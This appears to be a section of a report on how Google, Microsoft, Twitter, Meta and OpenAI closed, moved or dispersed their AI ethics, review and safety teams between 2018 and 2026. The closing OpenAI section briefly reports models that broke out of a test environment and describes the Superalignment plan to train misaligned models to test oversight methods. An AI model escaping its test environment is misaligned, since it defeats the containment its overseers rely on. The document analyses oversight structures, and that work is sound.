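At least five times between 2018 and April 2024, Google closed, regrouped or moved a group that checked its AI. The closest precedent for the 2026 transfer is from 2022, when Google put its Responsible Innovation team into global affairs. The five questions don't fit every case equally well because the groups did quite different work. One was a panel of outsiders who oversaw a health business, and another was a research team that published papers.

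### The outside reviewers of DeepMind Health

In February 2016 DeepMind launched a health unit and announced a panel of independent reviewers. The unit's main product was Streams, an app for doctors and nurses. Dominic King (2018), in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, explained that "pioneering technology should be matched with pioneering oversight". The panel's first report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017) listed nine members, including Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal The Lancet, and Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament. They met throughout the year and published annual reports on data protection, security, clinical benefits and their own governance. The second report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2018) came with links to DeepMind's agreements with four British hospital groups.

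*Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, November 2018) announced that the Streams team would join Google and said that Google's size would help the app reach more patients. Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App* reported that staff who worked on the app or on clinical evaluations would move to a new business, Google Health, while the researchers stayed at DeepMind. DeepMind confirmed that it would scrap the panel, at least in its current form, arguing that the panel focused too much on Britain and was "unlikely to be the right structure" for an international business.

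That reason made some sense, since a panel of British experts is not an obvious choice to oversee a product used in other countries. But it supported adding foreign members or setting up a second panel more than it supported ending outside review. Google talked in 2018 about restructuring the group, but by April 2019 it was reportedly disbanding the panel, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*. Earlier that month, Google had also cancelled a new outside council on advanced technology after criticism of some of its members.

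The panel's members had reportedly already questioned how much information they could get, how much power their recommendations had, and whether DeepMind could stay independent of Google. They may therefore have had little access or authority to lose, but the public lost a yearly report that the company did not write.

Oversight by the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, continued after the move, and the office said it expected the measures set out in its audits to remain in place. Google could not end this oversight by reorganizing the business under review, as it could with a voluntary panel.

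### Gebru, Mitchell and the regrouping under Croak

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI research team. In late 2020, Gebru was in a dispute with the company over a paper she had co-written about the biases of large language models and the carbon emissions from the computing they need. Google used such models in answering almost every English search query. *Timnit Gebru’s ouster shows how Big Tech dominates AI ethics* (Schwab, 2021) reports that Google wanted the authors to retract the paper or remove the names of Google staff from it, and that Gebru refused. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI work, said the paper "ignored too much relevant research" on recent improvements, according to Silicon Republic's *Google VP Marian Croak named head of responsible AI research*.

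Gebru no longer worked at Google by the end of December. VentureBeat wrote that Google had fired her, while Google wrote in its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* that "a prominent researcher left".

Mitchell then reportedly searched emails for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Google investigated Mitchell for five weeks, VentureBeat reports, and fired her on February 19, 2021. The company said she had removed confidential business documents and other employees' private data from its networks, according to Fortune (2021). Its stated grounds concerned security rather than her research, though she probably would not have searched the emails without the dispute over the paper.

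Google put several teams working on responsible AI under a single executive, Marian Croak, to try to stabilize them (Grant and Bass, 2021, *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*). It fired Mitchell the next day. Croak said she wanted people to have "the conversation in a more diplomatic way". Members of the Ethical AI team had asked Google to rebuild their trust, but VentureBeat noted that the announcement mentioned no steps to do so. One member complained that the team had been "the last to know about a massive reorganisation".

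Samy Bengio, who had managed Gebru and Mitchell, lost some of his responsibilities in the reorganization. He resigned less than seven weeks later, according to Fortune (2021). The team had lost both of its leaders and their manager in about four months.

Only Bengio's departure could have resulted from the reorganization, because Gebru left before it and Mitchell was already under investigation. Bengio told staff only that he wanted to pursue other opportunities. The reorganization did not change the top of the reporting line, since Croak reported to Dean, who had publicly defended Google in the dispute.

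Of the five questions, this case bears mainly on who stayed and what they could publish, because the team did research and had no power over launches. Google afterwards updated its review of research papers "to increase consistency and transparency", had personnel specialists look at certain sensitive departures, and more than doubled the size of its staff retention team. These are reasonable responses, but Google's own account is the source for all of them, and a more consistent review can also lead managers to object more consistently to embarrassing papers.

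### How Responsible Innovation reviewed projects

Croak's researchers studied responsible AI, while a separate team, Responsible Innovation (RESIN), applied the company's rules to particular projects. Jen Gennai, who helped write Google's AI Principles, founded RESIN in 2018. The principles were a public list of objectives and of AI uses that Google promised not to pursue, such as weapons. According to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*, the team drew on experts in ethics, human rights, user research and racial justice.

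RESIN was one of three groups in a new review structure and handled daily operations and first assessments, according to 9to5Google. Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, announced the structure. WinBuzzer reports that he said Google had completed 100 reviews, most of which had found projects in line with the principles, and that some had led to changes in research on visual speech recognition, or lip-reading. The policy department was therefore presenting the reviews to the public about four years before it took over the reviewers.

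Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) explains how a review worked. A product or research team applied through an internal website. Reviewers listed the ways the project might hurt people, estimated how bad, likely and frequent each harm would be, and matched the harms to safeguards. They also weighed the harm of not launching, such as doctors going without a useful diagnostic tool. They then gave "launch guidance", which could be an approval, an approval with recommendations or a request for more thorough rework. The update's examples of guidance did not include an outright refusal, and most projects that went through the team's fairness consultations could launch if their developers followed the suggestions.

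Google wrote that teams from Search, YouTube, Ads and the Assistant had "requested" reviews in 2022, which suggests that RESIN was more a service colleagues used than a checkpoint they had to pass. Its influence therefore probably depended on other teams wanting its advice, though some product areas, such as Google's cloud business, also had their own ethics reviews.

Imagen, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions, is the clearest case of the reviews leading to restrictions. Reviewers recognized that people could use it for deepfakes, violent images and pornography. Google at first blocked all pictures of people, even in tests by its own staff. The testers were disappointed, particularly because other companies' models could draw people. Researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces to test whether existing software could detect photorealistic ones. It could, so Google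 allowed pictures of people without photorealistic faces.

Google still didn't release Imagen to the public in 2022, explaining that the model tended to draw people with lighter skin and to show professions according to Western gender stereotypes. Google is describing its own good conduct here, and it doesn't separate what RESIN advised from what the researchers decided on their own. The sequence of events is still believable because it includes a complaint from users and a restriction that Google relaxed only after a test.

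In the same document, Google announced that it had "recently" moved RESIN into its Office of Compliance and Integrity, which is part of global affairs. *Responsible AI* (Croak and Gennai, 2023) presented the document on January 11, 2023, so the move was probably in the second half of 2022. Google said the move was for "more centralized governance across all Google product areas" and called it a sign of growing maturity.

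This argument had some merit. The reviewers' new method for assessing risk borrowed from the compliance office and considered upcoming regulation in the United States and the European Union. A compliance office can also tell a product team that a problem may be illegal, which is often harder to ignore than being told that it conflicts with a list of principles. The team kept its name, its director and its job. At the start of 2023, Google's answers to the five questions would have looked fairly good.

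### The Bard review

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, before Google had a comparable chatbot on the market. To catch up, Google hurried to release Bard, which at first ran on a version of LaMDA, a language model for conversation. Google had been cautious with LaMDA, which had gone through eleven separate reviews by then.

Gennai suggested to colleagues that a product might need to reach only about 80 or 85 percent on fairness to be ready for launch, according to Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation. Google also asked employees to try Bard. One called it "a pathological liar", according to The Star's version of the same investigation, *Google's rush to win in AI led to ethical lapses, employees say* (2023). Another wrote in February 2023 that Bard was "worse than useless" and added, "please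 do not launch". Nearly 7,000 people saw that message, and many agreed that Bard often contradicted itself or got simple facts wrong.

In March, two of Gennai's reviewers recommended in a risk evaluation that Google block the launch of Bard, which they thought could make dangerous or false statements. Gennai overruled them, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. People who spoke to the New York Times said she had altered the document to remove the recommendation and play down the risks, Business Insider India reports. Gennai said that the decision had not been hers alone, and that she had "added to the list of potential risks from the reviewers" and passed the analysis to a more senior group. Google opened Bard to the public soon afterwards, calling it an experiment.

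Gennai's answer and the accusation can both be true, since she could have added risks to the list and also removed the advice not to launch. If the senior group knew that two reviewers had wanted to stop the release, it chose to accept the risk, as managers are entitled to do. If it did not know, the review failed to give the group information it was supposed to provide. The published accounts do not establish whether the group knew, and those who accused Gennai did so anonymously.

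RESIN was already in the compliance office at the time, so the episode is the closest available evidence, though weak, of what happens to an unwelcome finding in global affairs. The person accused of softening the finding was the team's founder, who had run it since 2018, and none of the reports mentions pressure from policy executives. The race with ChatGPT explains the decision well enough, and Google might have launched Bard in March 2023 even if RESIN had been in a research laboratory.

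The episode better illustrates the limits of the reviewers' authority. They could make a recommendation, but it reached the people who decided only through their director. A team in that position depends heavily on one manager's courage and judgment. The AI responsibility team could have the same weakness if its results reach DeepMind's Launch Review forum only through Helen King and her new superiors. Letting evaluators attach their own unedited conclusion would take little effort and would fix the problem in any department.

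### More reviews, then a split

After the move to the compliance office, the number of reviews more than doubled in a year, to over 500 in 2023, according to Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023). Google also expanded the remit to cover all generative AI projects, so for those projects a review no longer depended on a team requesting one.

Google was doing 500 reviews a year, or about two every working day. To manage this volume, it used a single company-wide process to check early product designs against legal requirements, expected legislation, technical standards and its own principles. It gave product teams written guides to common risks so they could handle many of them without help. It also worked on automating more of its adversarial testing, drawing on feedback from over 1,000 employees in 39 countries and regions.

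A more standard process probably catches familiar problems more reliably. It is less suited to long arguments like the one Google had over Imagen, and a count of reviews doesn't measure how many of them changed anything. Google also reached a different decision on pictures of people in 2023. It discussed deepfakes and misinformation again, weighed them against the benefits for small businesses and artists, and agreed to make the technology available with filters and strict testing. Better filters may have justified this. The fact that rivals already offered such pictures may have too, although it had not been enough to change Google's mind a year earlier.

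Google was meanwhile preparing to spread AI reviews across more of the company. It wrote in the 2023 update that it was building them into its general system for managing business risks and "working to integrate and expand" its AI Principles operations "across different functions". Some product areas had developed their own reviews. Google used the language of the three lines model, describing its general risk system as a foundation for "first-line reviews", in which product teams check their own work.

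News broke in January 2024 that Google had split up RESIN. Gennai had left the team suddenly, and Google had moved 90% of its members to the trust and safety team, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. The change left employees doubting whether Google could keep its promise to develop AI responsibly.

Trust and safety was also part of global affairs, by the same account, so most of the reviewers stayed in the same department, and nine in ten of them apparently kept their jobs. But RESIN had existed to judge projects against the AI Principles, and its members now joined a much broader group that also had to deal with abuse of existing products. They had lost the director who founded the team and, it seems, the team itself. In this report's terms, the change was closer to a dispersal than to a transfer, even though most people went to the same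 group.

The teams' duties are harder to trace than their members. In April 2024 Google said it was investing more in AI testing within trust and safety and standardizing the requirements for launching AI features. Two years later, Google (2026) wrote that AI launches undergo "expert reviews" to confirm that they meet its standards. Some form of review has therefore survived, but the term "expert reviews" does not identify the department that does it. Before 2024, an outsider could name the responsible team and its head, so a journalist who heard that the reviewers had objected to a launch knew whom to ask for a response.

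By early December 2026, the AI responsibility team had been in global affairs for about three months, and RESIN's history suggests that this is too soon to judge the transfer. Less than a year after RESIN entered the compliance office, it still had its leader and was doing more reviews than ever, and the Bard dispute was the only public sign of trouble. In the second year, it was split up and stopped being a separate team. A judgment made three months after RESIN's move would have missed both the growth and the split.

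The comparison has limits because RESIN could do much of its work from documents and meetings, while King's group depends on early access to unfinished models. A transfer could therefore hurt King's group sooner.

### Into DeepMind in 2024, out of it in 2026

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the AI group in its research division, so that one laboratory would build its strongest models. Responsible AI work stayed in the research division, according to Fortune (2023). For the next year, much of Google's research on the subject was therefore in a different department from the people building Gemini.

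Google ended this arrangement in April 2024. In a memo to employees, Pichai moved the remaining teams that built models from the research division to DeepMind, along with the Responsible AI teams, so that they would be near the models. He presented the changes mainly as a way to simplify decisions and work faster, but he also promised a stronger "feedback loop between models, products, and users".

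The move probably improved the researchers' access, at least formally, but it gave them no published authority over launches. Having more responsible-AI staff in DeepMind also didn't guarantee prompt safety reporting, since Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 before publishing its model card. There is no public count of how many of the researchers were still there a year later. Some may have moved again in August 2026 with King's group, but nobody seems to have traced individuals between the two moves.

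Google's reason in 2026, that it wanted its responsibility teams closer together, conflicts with its reason in 2024. Google could have been honest both times if its needs had changed. By 2026 Gemini was part of far more products, and Google was integrating DeepMind into the rest of the company, as Blueprint for Free Speech reports. If trust and safety is still in global affairs, the transfer also put King's team in the same department as many of the people who check those products, so Google's statement may be literally true in that sense.

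Google may also have learned something between 2024 and 2026, for instance that evaluators in the laboratory adopted the developers' attitude to risk or duplicated the work of trust and safety. Such a finding would be a good reason to reverse the earlier move, but Google has not claimed to have made one. In its short 2026 statement, it did not mention the earlier move or explain why it now mattered less for evaluators to be close to the models.

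A simpler explanation is that Google was reorganizing its businesses for reasons other than safety, and the people who checked them moved or lost their roles as a result. The health panel ended in 2018 because Google was taking over Streams. The Responsible AI researchers followed the model builders in 2024, and the evaluators left in 2026 during a larger effort to fold DeepMind into Google. The reason given for moving the safety team could then be a real advantage of the new place without having caused the move. This explanation does not fit the regrouping under Croak, which was a response to a crisis in the ethics team itself.

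Repeated moves may do harm even when each has a decent reason, because each can break the informal contacts evaluators rely on. RESIN spent little more than a year in the compliance office before Google split it up, and the Responsible AI teams changed departments a year after being left out of the Brain merger. Nobody has measured this harm at Google, but it would come on top of any advantage or disadvantage of the new department.

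The argument from 2024 fits the AI responsibility team's weapons tests, while its studies of chatbot users might well benefit from being near trust and safety. Google could have kept part of King's group at DeepMind and moved the rest, as it had divided its responsibility teams in 2024. Some staff asked for roughly this when they requested to stay at DeepMind, but Google refused.

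## Teams closed or dispersed at Microsoft, Twitter and Meta

Google split up RESIN but apparently kept most of the jobs and some form of review. Microsoft, Twitter and Meta also broke up similar teams between 2022 and 2025, with more varied results. A company that closes a team may hand the work to other people or stop doing it, and the announcement can sound much the same either way.

### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

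In 2022 Microsoft had both an Office of Responsible AI and an Ethics and Society team. The office, founded in 2019, wrote the company's rules on AI. The team was part of the AI organization and worked with the people designing particular products. A former employee quoted in Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* said that colleagues would read the office's principles and not know how they applied. The team showed them how, and wrote rules where none existed.

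The team worked on design questions that were too specific for company-wide rules, such as what a picture generator should do when a user types in the name of a living painter. Such rules can require developers to consider whom a product might hurt, but they don't settle cases like this. The team also invented Judgment Call, a role-playing game in which designers imagined the harm a product could do while they could still change the design. More recently, it had been looking for risks in Microsoft's plan to put OpenAI's models into all of its software.

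The team had about 30 members at its largest, in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganization in October 2022 left it with about seven. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, explained the change in a staff meeting, and Platformer obtained the audio. He said the pressure from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, to get OpenAI's newest models to customers fast was "very very high", so he would move much of the team elsewhere. One employee asked him to reconsider, citing the harm that Microsoft's products had already done to society. Montgomery answered that he probably would not, because "the pressures remain the same".

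Montgomery's remarks are better evidence of a motive than a press statement, because he made them privately and they did not flatter the company. He had some reason to blame his superiors for an unpopular decision, but his explanation fits what Microsoft was doing at the time. It had invested $11 billion in OpenAI, and it told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would be worth $2 billion a year.

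Montgomery also told the team, "it's not that it's going away — it's that it's evolving". He wanted more of the work done inside the product teams and less in a central group. About five months later, on March 6, 2023, he called the remaining members to an online meeting, where they learned that Microsoft was closing the team. They lost their jobs in a round of 10,000 layoffs.

Microsoft gave its own account in May 2023, in *Reflecting on our responsible AI program*. Natasha Crampton, who ran the Office of Responsible AI, wrote that the company had invested in the team that sold access to OpenAI's models and had moved Ethics and Society members into user research and design teams. It then closed what was left of Ethics and Society, which affected seven people. Crampton said experience had shown which structures worked best for spreading responsible practices across the company, and did not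 mention pressure to ship.

The two accounts agree on nearly all the facts. Both could be right about the reason, because an ethics specialist who sits with the designers can settle in an afternoon a question that would take a central team weeks. But the remaining members told Platformer that seven people were too few to carry out their plans, so the October dispersal had probably ended much of the team's work before Microsoft closed the team.

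### What happened to the memo about artists

Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, was one of Microsoft's first public products built with OpenAI. The Ethics and Society team tested it in 2022, before its release. The testers typed an artist's name and a medium and got pictures that were "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". In a memo, they warned that this could hurt artists' livelihoods and that the artists' complaints would damage Microsoft's brand. They added that probably few artists had agreed to let anyone train a model on their work. They also objected to OpenAI's new terms, which gave users full ownership of the pictures they made.

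The team listed several possible safeguards, and Platformer describes two. Microsoft could block prompts containing the names of living artists, which would have prevented the easiest kind of imitation. It could also build a marketplace that showed an artist's work for sale when a user searched for the artist's name, which would have turned some of the demand for imitations into income for the artist.

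Microsoft launched the tool in a few countries in October 2022, the same month it shrank the team. Employees say the company had adopted neither safeguard. Microsoft says it changed the tool before the launch to address the concerns in the memo, and that the memo led to more work by its responsible-AI staff. At the time, Microsoft publicly described sensible measures for different problems from those in the memo, including blocklists and automatic filters to reduce offensive prompts, and technology to address bias.

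On March 21, 2023, fifteen days after closing the team, Microsoft brought the image generator to its new AI version of Bing. Microsoft's *Create images with your words* (2023) promised controls on harmful or unsafe images and a small icon marking each picture as AI-generated. An early version of the tool's help page, quoted in PC Gamer's *Bing's AI image generator allows artists to 'limit' its access*, said that living artists could report their names to Microsoft "for limiting the creation of images associated with their names". PC Gamer complained that the page offered to limit such images rather than block them, and that it covered the subject in a single sentence.

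After a craze for fake Disney film posters of people's dogs, Microsoft told the Financial Times in November 2023 that it would also let celebrities and organizations, not just artists, make such requests, according to Boing Boing (2023). Microsoft still offered this option in June 2026 through a form for reporting concerns, according to its *Frequently asked questions*.

Microsoft therefore ended up with a weaker version of the team's first proposal, which would have protected every living artist by default. Under Microsoft's version, artists have to ask for protection, so they must know that the tool exists and can imitate them, and then find the form. The advantages are that Microsoft doesn't have to compile a list of all living artists and that users can still name the ones who don't mind. A default block would also have been incomplete. The journalist Harry McCracken got the tool to draw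 Mickey Mouse by describing the character without naming him, and a user could presumably describe a painter's style in the same way.

The memo may have led to the request form, or Microsoft might have added one anyway once artists complained. The marketplace seems never to have appeared. It is also unclear whether a larger team would have achieved more, since the team wrote the memo before or just after losing most of its members and could not make Microsoft adopt either proposal.

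Microsoft now makes its own image models, one of which runs in Image Creator. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes how it tested them. The developers named violence, nudity and child safety as the key risks, tried the first model without filters, then added filters and searched for harmful pictures that still got through. For the second model, they also checked more than 2,000 pictures by hand. This is more systematic than anything Platformer reports about the 2022 tests. But the key risks do not include harm to artists' livelihoods, and a tester looking for nudity will not notice that a harmless landscape closely copies a living painter.

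### Who does the work at Microsoft now

Other groups at Microsoft were already testing OpenAI's models before the October 2022 reorganization. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) dates the first exploratory work on GPT-4, the model behind the new Bing, to late summer 2022. Microsoft and OpenAI attacked the model with no safeguards in place to see how it behaved. A mixed team of experts then ran several rounds of attacks on Bing before the public preview. To measure how often problems occurred, specialists wrote templates for risky conversations, a program played the user, and GPT-4 labelled the results under guidelines adapted from human experts' guidelines. The document credits the Office of Responsible AI, the engineering teams, Microsoft Research and Aether, an internal advisory committee.

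The tests show that closing Ethics and Society did not end safety testing at Microsoft, though they did not prevent every problem. During the preview, Microsoft found that very long chats could make Bing repetitive or give it the wrong tone, so it limited the length of conversations.

When news of the closure broke, Microsoft replied that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI over six years. In May 2023 Crampton put the number at nearly 350, including 129 full-time. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) reports over 400 by the end of 2023, up 16.6% in six months. More than half of them worked on it full-time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024). If Microsoft counted the same way both times, it added at least 70 full-time people in 2023, more than twice as many as Ethics and Society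 had ever employed.

The totals reveal little about the kind of work, however. Bloomberg Law notes that the new members included existing employees, so part of the growth may have come from giving people a second job title. In *Who’s Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, assumed the equivalent of 300 full-time jobs, or about 4% of an outside estimate of 7,133 AI employees in March 2023. It also pointed out that "responsibility" covers a very wide range of topics, so someone who trains the sales staff counts the same as someone who tells a product team that its plan will hurt artists.

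Microsoft later put more emphasis on structure and on the number of reviews. Its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes vice presidents who answer for responsible AI in their parts of the company, with division leads and "champions" below them. The 2026 report lists nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, or about ten every working day. The Office of Responsible AI also handled more than 450 cases in its Sensitive Uses programme, almost a quarter of all cases since 2019. The programme covers uses that could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, injure them, or restrict their human rights, and Image Creator's effect on painters does not fit any of these categories very well.

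The closest thing to a successor may be the Emerging Technologies programme, which the office started in 2025, about two years after Microsoft closed the team. Microsoft released many AI products in between. The programme's staff advise product teams about new abilities, such as AI systems that remember their users, before the company has a formal policy on them, which is much like making rules where there are none.

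Microsoft kept most of the people in Ethics and Society in October 2022, but it has not said how many of them were still doing ethics work a year later. It continued and expanded the team's testing and reviewing. Design teams whose managers were under pressure to ship became responsible for proposing different products, as the memo had done. The people who moved into the design teams probably saw new products earlier than before, so their access may have improved. Ethics and Society seems to have had no power to delay a launch, so it had little release authority to lose. The team had published its design tools online, but the public learned of the memo only because someone gave it to Platformer.

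Microsoft also offers a comparison for where Google put its evaluators. Crampton reported to Brad Smith, the company's president, who also oversees its legal and policy work. Her office has lasted seven years, so such an office can survive under a policy executive. But it does different work from the group Google moved, which tests models. Crampton's office mainly writes rules and reviews proposals, and a separate AI Red Team carries out attacks on models. Smith also co-chairs Microsoft's Responsible AI Council with Kevin Scott, one of the two executives Montgomery named as the source of the pressure.

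### Twitter's machine-learning ethics team

Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team (META, unrelated to the company Meta) studied Twitter's algorithms and published unflattering results, which few companies have allowed. Twitter formed the team in 2021 and put Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist, in charge. According to Gizmodo (2022), Twitter deliberately recruited researchers who had publicly criticized the technology industry.

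The team was best known for studying the software that chose which part of a large picture to show in Twitter's timeline. Users had complained that it favoured white faces. The team found evidence of racial bias, and Twitter stopped using the software. The team also ran a "bias bounty", a contest in which outsiders looked for biases in an algorithm, much as security companies pay people to find bugs. It also studied amplification, meaning which posts Twitter's ranking shows to more people than would otherwise see them. A 2021 study by Twitter researchers found that the ranking boosted right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning ones in most of the countries examined.

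Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* praised this approach but noted that it was fragile, because nobody required Twitter to do such research and any executive or board member could easily have argued against it. It helped that Twitter was smaller than Google or Facebook, since an embarrassing finding was less likely to cause a worldwide scandal.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022 and about a week later began laying off roughly half of its 7,500 employees. Kristian Lum, a member of the ethics team, wrote that the company had dismissed everyone on the team but one person. Musk also cut the whole human rights team. Money explains much of this, since his managers were looking for savings of $1.5 million to $3 million a day from servers and cloud services alone. Chowdhury thought that politics mattered too, and had been worried before the takeover. She told Wired, as quoted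 by the Berkman Klein Center (2023), that people mistook such teams' work for part of a "woke liberal agenda" when it was scientific.

The team's members left Twitter, and the team lost its remit, its access to the company's data and its ability to publish. It apparently had no formal power over launches, but it still got Twitter to drop a piece of software, because it had evidence and the company had let it publish. This authority was weak because it depended on managers who cared what the public thought of the results.

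Gizmodo asked Twitter whether work on AI accountability would continue and did not get an immediate answer. In March 2023 the company published much of the code behind its recommendations. Outsiders could then read how the system combined different signals, but they would also have needed data on what millions of users saw to find out which politicians it favoured. That data had become harder to get. In the same month, Platformer cited a Wired report that Twitter was charging at least $42,000 a month for access, more than most researchers could pay. Twitter had stopped its internal research and made outside research more expensive, and nobody else seems to have been able to take over the work.

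Twitter's case shows how vulnerable voluntary safety and ethics work can be, more than it shows the effects of an ordinary reorganization, because a new owner was dismissing half of the staff across all kinds of jobs. Google's tests for weapons risks are better protected, because SB 53 requires the company to follow its published safety framework, which depends on those tests. Its studies of how chatbots affect users are partly protected, since the framework covers harmful manipulation. Research on milder effects, such as loneliness, is closer to what Twitter's team did, and Google could end it without breaking a rule.

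### Meta's two dispersals

Meta broke up its Responsible Innovation team in 2022. The team had advised product developers on the possible harms of their products, much as Ethics and Society did at Microsoft. In November 2023, Meta dispersed its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to the group that builds its generative AI products. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company.

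The second change resembles the one Microsoft made in October 2022. It probably gave the members better access but less independence, and it separated them from colleagues who would have supported them in disagreements. Little is publicly known about what the former members worked on afterwards, so it is unclear whether Meta continued the team's work or only kept its staff.

### Meta's automated risk reviews

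Meta's changes to its risk reviews in 2025 are better documented, because journalists obtained internal documents. For years, reviewers had checked new features for threats to privacy, harm to minors and the spread of false or violent content. A product team could not send an update to billions of users until the reviewers agreed, which gave them more authority over releases than Google's published rules give its evaluators.

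In the spring of 2025 Meta began to automate most of these reviews. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025) describes the new process, based on an internal slide. The product team fills in a questionnaire about its project, and an AI system usually returns an "instant decision" that lists the areas of risk and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements and launches. People no longer review projects by default, but they still review some, such as those with new kinds of risk or those where the product team asks for it. Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments.

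The system's assessment depends heavily on its questionnaire. Suppose a team builds a feature that suggests new contacts to teenagers. Asked whether strangers can send messages to minors, the team truthfully answers no, because the feature only shows names and pictures. The system finds no serious risk. An experienced reviewer might have asked what an adult stranger could do once he appeared among a thirteen-year-old's suggestions. The questionnaire could include that question too, but the people most likely to think of it are the reviewers the software replaces.

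Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most engineers and product managers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges them partly on how fast they launch products. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". But he thought Meta could usefully automate some of the process, as long as it didn't go too far.

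Meta responded that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", would keep using human experts for "novel and complex issues", and would audit the system's decisions. Michel Protti, its chief privacy officer for product, told staff that the aim was to simplify decisions. The documents NPR saw are hard to reconcile with the claim about low-risk decisions, because they show Meta considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. A single change in one of these areas may well be low-risk, but a person or system still has to identify the changes that are not.

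There is a reasonable case for the new system. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, said that a company that wants to be both fast and careful will need more AI because people can do only so much, but that people must also check the machines. Automation can spare reviewers hundreds of trivial updates, which leaves more time for the difficult ones. It also treats similar cases alike, which tired reviewers may fail to do. The human reviews did not guarantee safety. A former employee who opposed the change told NPR that outside scrutiny of Meta's new products regularly found issues the company should have taken more seriously.

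The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, argued that AI cannot judge risks that depend on how people behave. It cited Meta's chatbots, which had held sexual conversations with minors, and said that Meta changed its rules only after several news outlets had reported on them. The example is alarming, but it concerns Meta's rules at least as much as who checked products against them. Strict reviewers applying the same bad rules would have approved the same chatbots. Better evidence would be how often Meta's auditors overturn automated decisions and how serious the mistakes were, but NPR's account includes no such figure.

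In October 2025, Meta dismissed more than 100 people from its risk organization, most of whom reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, according to employees cited in The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Protti wrote in a memo that replacing "bespoke, manual reviews" with a more consistent and automated process had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". According to the memo, as described in GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce*, the cuts affected a shared services team and programme managers for product risk. Meta also merged another group into a new office for regulatory compliance programmes.

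Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* found Protti's explanation plausible. Facebook had hired and fired in waves since 2020 and nearly doubled its revenue in four years, so its compliance work may well have been disorganized enough for better software to make some jobs unnecessary. The article also suggested executives may use AI as an excuse for layoffs they already wanted. Both explanations could apply at Meta, which announced 600 job cuts in its AI unit around the same time.

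Legal duties limited how far Meta could go. The affected teams seem to have been those that carried out its 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. Meta paid $5 billion and accepted independent audits every other year until 2039. It cannot stop reviewing privacy the way Twitter stopped studying its algorithms, but the settlement evidently left it room to change who does the reviewing. In the European Union, where the law on online platforms is stricter, Meta's Irish headquarters would keep control of decisions about products and user data, according to an internal announcement. A new feature may therefore get more human review for users in Dublin than for users in Chicago.

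Microsoft also uses a short questionnaire to sort its AI projects. According to its 2026 report, employees answer a few factual questions and the system then sends them the requirements that apply. Microsoft says experts gave guidance on its nearly 2,500 generative AI cases, while at Meta the product team usually checks its own compliance. This is Microsoft's own account, and at ten cases a day, the experts can't have had much time for most of them.

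The answers to the five questions form an unusual pattern for Meta's reviewers. The company kept the task, and in principle the new system may examine more projects than people could. It kept some of the staff and let more than 100 go. The remaining reviewers presumably have the same access as before to the projects that reach them, but they see far fewer. Publication is barely relevant because the reviewers never published, and the public knows about the new process from leaks. It is unclear whether Meta has changed the 90% target in 2026.

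The reviewers' biggest loss was their authority over releases, and it came before the layoffs. Meta introduced the automated process mainly in April and May 2025, when the reviewers still had their jobs and positions in the organization. When Protti told them in October that the company needed fewer of them, product teams had already been approving most of their own launches for about five months.

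## OpenAI's dissolved safety teams, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's Superalignment team studied how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, a problem that seemed years away, whereas Meta's reviewers checked features that were about to reach users. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, promised it a great deal of computing power, and dissolved it ten months later. It broke up two other groups in October 2024 and early 2026. In August 2026, the month of Google's transfer, OpenAI denied a report that it had also disbanded the team that tests its models for catastrophic risks. OpenAI had just paused some of its training, partly because its models had broken out of a test environment.

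### What the Superalignment team was for

Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. In 2023, developers did this largely by asking people to judge a model's answers and training the model to give more of the kind they preferred. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) argued that this method would stop working for systems much smarter than the people supervising them. A rater who can spot a rude reply might not notice a deliberate flaw in an impressive power grid design.

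The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on vast amounts of computing power. To train the system on tasks that people find hard to judge, the researchers would use AI to help evaluate other AI. They would check the result by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of it inside the model. They would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether their methods could detect the problem. OpenAI wanted to solve the main technical problems within four years, by July 2027. Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. Other groups kept working on problems with existing products, such as misuse and bias.

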